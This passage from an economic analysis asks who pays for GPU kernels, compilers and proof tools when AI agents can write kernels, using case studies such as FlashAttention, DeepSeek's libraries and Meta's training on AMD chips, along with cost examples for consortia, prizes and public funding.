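In the third row, the kernel exists, but the firms spend $900,000 more than necessary because they all do the same work. Small users still don't have the kernel. A hundred small firms that would each save $20,000 would gain $2 million from a published kernel, but none would pay $100,000 for it.

Competing programs for serving models already duplicate some work. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes how AMD reworked its program, ATOM, to handle coding agents, which send the same long conversation back to the model many times. With 48 requests at once, the rate at which ATOM reused earlier computation rose from 5.6% to 96.45%. One of the fixes addressed a problem caused by the workload, so competing programs face it too.

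Each firm that writes its own kernel also has to check it. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shrestha, 2026) applied twelve strict tests to 2,638 AI-written kernels that a public system had already accepted as correct, and found 39.5% of them broken. If checking accounts for $80,000 of each firm's $100,000, the ten firms spend $800,000 checking ten versions of one kernel, and some firms may still end up with a broken one.

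### Why firms share their improvements

A chip maker gains from faster software because the software makes its chips more attractive to buyers. Suppose a company sells $100 billion of chips a year and keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of sales. A $1 million kernel pays for itself if it raises one year's sales by about 0.0014%. No single customer has to pay for the kernel, and the chip maker has little reason to withhold it from any of them.

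This may explain why chip makers work on other companies' models. AMD worked with the Chinese company Moonshot AI to rebuild the software that serves AI agents on AMD's chips (AMD, 2026). *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project of NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, used agents to write kernels for Kimi Delta Attention, a form of attention from Moonshot AI. The kernels for the prompt-processing phase ran on average 2.05 times as fast as the official ones across six input sizes on an NVIDIA B200 chip. The team offered the code to FlashInfer, an open library of kernels for serving language models.

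Contributing code to the public version of a project, called upstreaming, can also reduce the work of maintaining it. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes a Triton compiler change that shows the risk of keeping code private. Triton used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with one combined instruction, which rounds once instead of twice and so can change the result. OpenAI removed this behaviour and added the combined instruction by hand to its own kernels that needed it, but didn't fix other firms' kernels. When an OpenAI engineer announced at a conference that the change was already in the public version, some of the audience hurriedly searched their code. If their kernels had been part of the public project, OpenAI could have updated them too.

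Publication also helps with recruitment. According to a slide from Together AI, one attraction of working there is contributing to open-source projects such as ThunderKittens, a set of building blocks for kernels.

Outsiders may also find errors. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK built TensorLean, a tool that tries to prove kernels correct. According to Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, they proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs. Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Columbia et CertiK présentent TensorLean* (2026), an AI-written summary, puts 23 of the bugs in FlashAttention and says the researchers reported all 38 to the affected projects. NVIDIA is seeking similar help with cuda-oxide, its open tool for writing GPU kernels in Rust. Pasham (2026) writes in *Provably Safe and Fast GPU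 Kernels in Rust* that the team released the tool's proof features early so that outsiders could try to break them.

### Why they withhold them

When a firm publishes a kernel it paid to develop, rivals can use it to cut their costs by as much as the firm does. If customers can switch easily, competition may then pass the saving on to them as lower prices, and the firm may never recover what it spent. If the firm keeps the kernel private, it can charge less than its rivals or keep a larger profit.

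That advantage lasts only until rivals find something as good. A private kernel might bring in $1 million a year while the firm is ahead, and cost $60,000 to maintain separately over its useful life. If rivals need a year to catch up, secrecy is clearly worth the cost. If their agents need two weeks, the advantage is worth only $38,000, and the firm would do better to publish at once if the public project will maintain the kernel. Cheaper search could therefore make firms more willing to share. But a firm with many private improvements may stay ahead by replacing each one as rivals catch up.

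Together AI works on open projects but sells access to a private engine for running models. Its *Benchmarking inference at scale* (2026) reports that this engine produced 31% more tokens per second than the fastest open engine tested on a coding-agent workload. The company ran the comparison itself, so the 31% may be too high, but a lead of that size would be a good reason to keep the engine private.

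### Who paid in four cases

| Case | Who paid | Who can use the result | Likely gain for those who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuDNN | NVIDIA | owners of NVIDIA chips, without the source code | more chip sales |
| FlashAttention | universities, public agencies and companies | everyone | research credit, cheaper computing, chip sales |
| DeepSeek's kernels | DeepSeek | everyone | reputation, staff, outside improvements |
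| Meta's training on AMD chips | Meta and AMD | users of AMD chips, for the published parts | a second supplier for Meta, chip sales for AMD |

NVIDIA doesn't charge separately for cuDNN, but the library runs only on NVIDIA's chips, so the company can recover its cost through chip sales. Keeping the code closed also makes it harder for AMD to copy. Customers get fast kernels but become more dependent on one supplier. NVIDIA added many of FlashAttention-4's published techniques to cuDNN, but outsiders can't as easily borrow improvements from cuDNN, because they can time its kernels but can't read the source code.

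FlashAttention had no single sponsor. Researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo developed the first version with company money and grants from American public agencies, including the National Science Foundation. Contributors to the third version included people from Princeton University, Together AI, Meta, NVIDIA and the consultancy Colfax Research. Every large AI developer could use the result, though most had paid nothing towards it. No firm had to cover the whole cost, and several of the firms involved had large computing bills or sold chips, so this case fits Olson's argument better than it fits the example with ten equal firms.

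DeepSeek published several of its low-level programs in February 2025, including the matrix multiplication library DeepGEMM and the program described earlier that balances experts across GPUs. DeepSeek paid for the work, and competitors could use it immediately. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company lost little by publishing and that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work.

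The balancing program shows how a lab that shares its software can benefit when others improve it. Cheng's team started its AI search from DeepSeek's version and published a program that also beats a leading lab's private one. DeepSeek can now use a much faster program than the one it shared. The other lab can use the new program too, but its private one has lost most of its value.

Meta, by contrast, paid because it wanted to train models on AMD's chips, to cut costs and avoid depending on NVIDIA. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, to AMD's MI350X. Code written for NVIDIA's chips ran on AMD's after automatic translation, but often slowly, because years of tuning had fitted it to NVIDIA's hardware. AI agents compiled the translated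 code and used the error messages to repair it until it worked. They also wrote substitutes for missing NVIDIA libraries.

Further work on kernels, libraries and the models themselves made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with directly translated code. The forward pass of one of Meta's attention kernels took 0.59 milliseconds, down from 1.47. AMD's library for communication between chips had been half as fast as NVIDIA's, and the team brought it to within 10–15%. Across a representative set of models, the MI350X then averaged 101% of the B200's throughput, and Meta now trains on tens of thousands of MI350Xs. But Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts and the MI350X to 1,000, so similar throughput doesn't mean equal energy efficiency.

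Forty-six of the paper's 58 authors work at Meta and 12 at AMD, which suggests that Meta did much of the work and AMD shared the cost. The two companies contributed their methods to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, AMD's software for its chips, so other AMD customers benefit. Meta still had good reason to pay. If it spends $10 billion a year on accelerators and having a credible second supplier lowers the price it pays by 2% (both assumptions), it saves $200 million a year. Sharing the code may also help Meta, because more AMD customers means more people maintaining AMD's software.

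### Whether agents make shared compilers unnecessary

Compilers are among the most expensive shared components because engineers have to extend them for every new chip. Earlier projects tried to share that cost. MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, gave developers a common base so that they did not have to build "the same infrastructure over and over", according to Modular, an AI software company. If AI agents can write fast code for a chip directly, firms may no longer need that common base.

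*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-6 Astra do the compiler's job of translating Triton kernels into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. An automatic test compared each result with the original on difficult inputs, timed it and sent the findings back to the model. The resulting kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the Triton-compiled versions, which the team had tuned for each chip. Simple kernels generally cost less than $1.50 in model use, and matrix multiplications and convolutions about $5 to $12.

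Even a small user could recover the $15 search budget. The best FlashAttention kernel on a B200 was 1.37 times as fast as Triton's, which cuts running time by 27%. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the savings cover the budget once the old kernel would have run for about 19 hours, not counting the cost of checking. The result depends on a very recent model, though. On one matrix multiplication, GPT-6 Astra matched Triton, while GPT-5.4 reached only 0.73 times Triton's speed.

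On November 3, 2026, the developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning, argued for a common foundation in a post that Barber quotes at length. They describe writing a kernel as a search in which every model call and test takes time and money. A shared foundation can give all agents the same tools for finding errors and narrowing the search, so that each team doesn't have to build its own. Agents would still choose their own optimisations. The developers accept that a future compiler may not compile anything, but they expect that agents will still need a common intermediate representation (the form in which a compiler stores a program while working on it) so that tools can analyse the program and prove it correct.

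Apache TVM has already begun to build a shared foundation for kernels. In June, Apache TVM (2026) introduced TIRx, which is meant for kernels written by both experts and agents. An earlier project from Apache TVM (2025) provides a small common interface through which programs can call kernels, regardless of the language or compiler that produced them.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports the TVM developers' view. They gave the same model the same task, writing a kernel that groups data points into clusters, and let it use up to 80 million tokens. In one set of runs, the model wrote in a special representation that a compiler could check for errors before the code ran. In the other, it wrote NVIDIA code directly. The median result was 1.144 times the speed of an existing tuned kernel with the representation and 0.928 times without it. However, each set had only three runs, and the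 best direct run reached 1.151 times. Tianqi Chen, who created TVM, co-wrote the paper, so this support is not independent.

Together AI, by contrast, found while building its compiler that intermediate representations could not express some useful optimisations, in a passage Barber quotes. Agents with the full source code spent about 20% of their time reading it, but they could reach higher speeds. Giving agents a collection of expert knowledge reduced the speed-ups they achieved in the same amount of time by 25–31%.

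In *Retire the Abstractions* (2026), Sul and Ré, two of the people behind ThunderKittens, predict that agents will soon replace specialised languages for writing kernels, including their own. They wrote a large kernel with agents and deleted the layer of shared code that they had needed a year earlier. But they also point out that ten teams using ThunderKittens all test the same basic operations, while ten teams with custom kernels each have their own problems. Sul and Ré could delete their layer because they kept reference programs and knew what a correct result looked like.

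Costa and colleagues' results show how much such checks matter. In one experiment, they accepted a kernel only if Volta, an existing proof tool, could prove that it did the same computation as the Triton original. The table gives speeds on a B200 relative to Triton.

| Kernel | Best version that passed numerical tests | Best version with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix times vector | 1.15× | 1.15× |
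| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 0.24× |
| FlashAttention | 1.37× | 0.78× |
| Convolution | 1.35× | 0.77× |

Most of the gains disappeared because Volta did not support the newest chip instructions. After the team extended it, Volta could verify most of the fast kernels, but the code that must be correct for the proofs to be valid grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines. An agent can therefore replace much of a compiler, but someone still has to update the proof tool for each new chip. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, similarly expects agents to write more low-level code and to make compiler infrastructure more important. There is now a stronger case for sharing tests and proof tools than for sharing the part of a compiler that generates code.

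Firms will also differ in how much they need shared code. vLLM is giving up full compatibility with PyTorch's compiler to run faster on the newest chips, and is adding portable components for users with older or less common hardware. According to PyTorchKR's *vLLM의 하드웨어에 구애받지 않는 모델* (2026), these components come within 3.4% of the specialised version's throughput on an H100, averaged over three models. A 3.4% loss raises the cost of the same work by about 3.5%, which is $3.5 million a year for a firm that would otherwise spend $100 million and $35,000 for one that would spend $1 million. The larger firm would save enough to justify writing its own kernels. If large firms leave, then on Olson's argument the shared version loses the users most likely to pay for it.

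### Ways to pay for shared work

A foundation can own a project on behalf of all its users. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts several AI projects, and in 2026 it added Helion, a tool for writing kernels that run well on different chips. Firms may contribute more readily when no competitor can take the project over. A foundation can also set rules for how a project is changed, and such rules might have given other firms more warning about the change to Triton. But someone still has to pay the engineers, and companies can use the software without becoming members.

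In a consortium, firms agree to split the cost. Four of the ten equal firms could fund the $1 million kernel, since each would pay $250,000 and save $300,000. With three, each would pay $333,000 and lose money. The firms can avoid that risk by pledging to pay only if at least four sign. Each would still prefer to be one of the six that get the kernel for free, so four may never sign. The consortium could restrict the kernel to its members, but then small firms would lose access to something that costs almost nothing to share.

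A prize pays only for a working result, and the organiser can require the winner to publish it. *ForgeKernel* (2026), a paper on a kernel-writing system, cites one set of entries from a contest for AI-written kernels that the machine-learning conference MLSys held with FlashInfer in 2026. Contests can duplicate work, but contestants can reduce this by sharing what they learn. According to maderix's *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, more than 60 agents coordinated through a common message board in the Fast Gemma Challenge, run by Google and the AI company Hugging Face. If ten equally good teams compete for $200,000, each can expect to win $20,000 on average, so the money alone doesn't justify spending more than that. AI agents make it realistic to compete on such a budget. A prize also needs a very good evaluator, because contestants have a strong incentive to exploit any flaw in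 it.

Governments can pay for work that no firm would fund, and they already support research in this field. For example, Chinese public grants partly funded the kernel-optimising system built by Zeng and colleagues. But public money is often slow to arrive. If a kernel is useful for 24 months, waiting a year for a grant loses half of its value. Tests and proof tools are better suited to public funding because much of the work carries over to later chips. Suppose a proof tool costs $500,000 and cuts the cost of checking each kernel from $80,000 to $20,000. One firm would have to check nine kernels to recover the cost, but ten firms sharing the tool would recover it after checking one kernel each.
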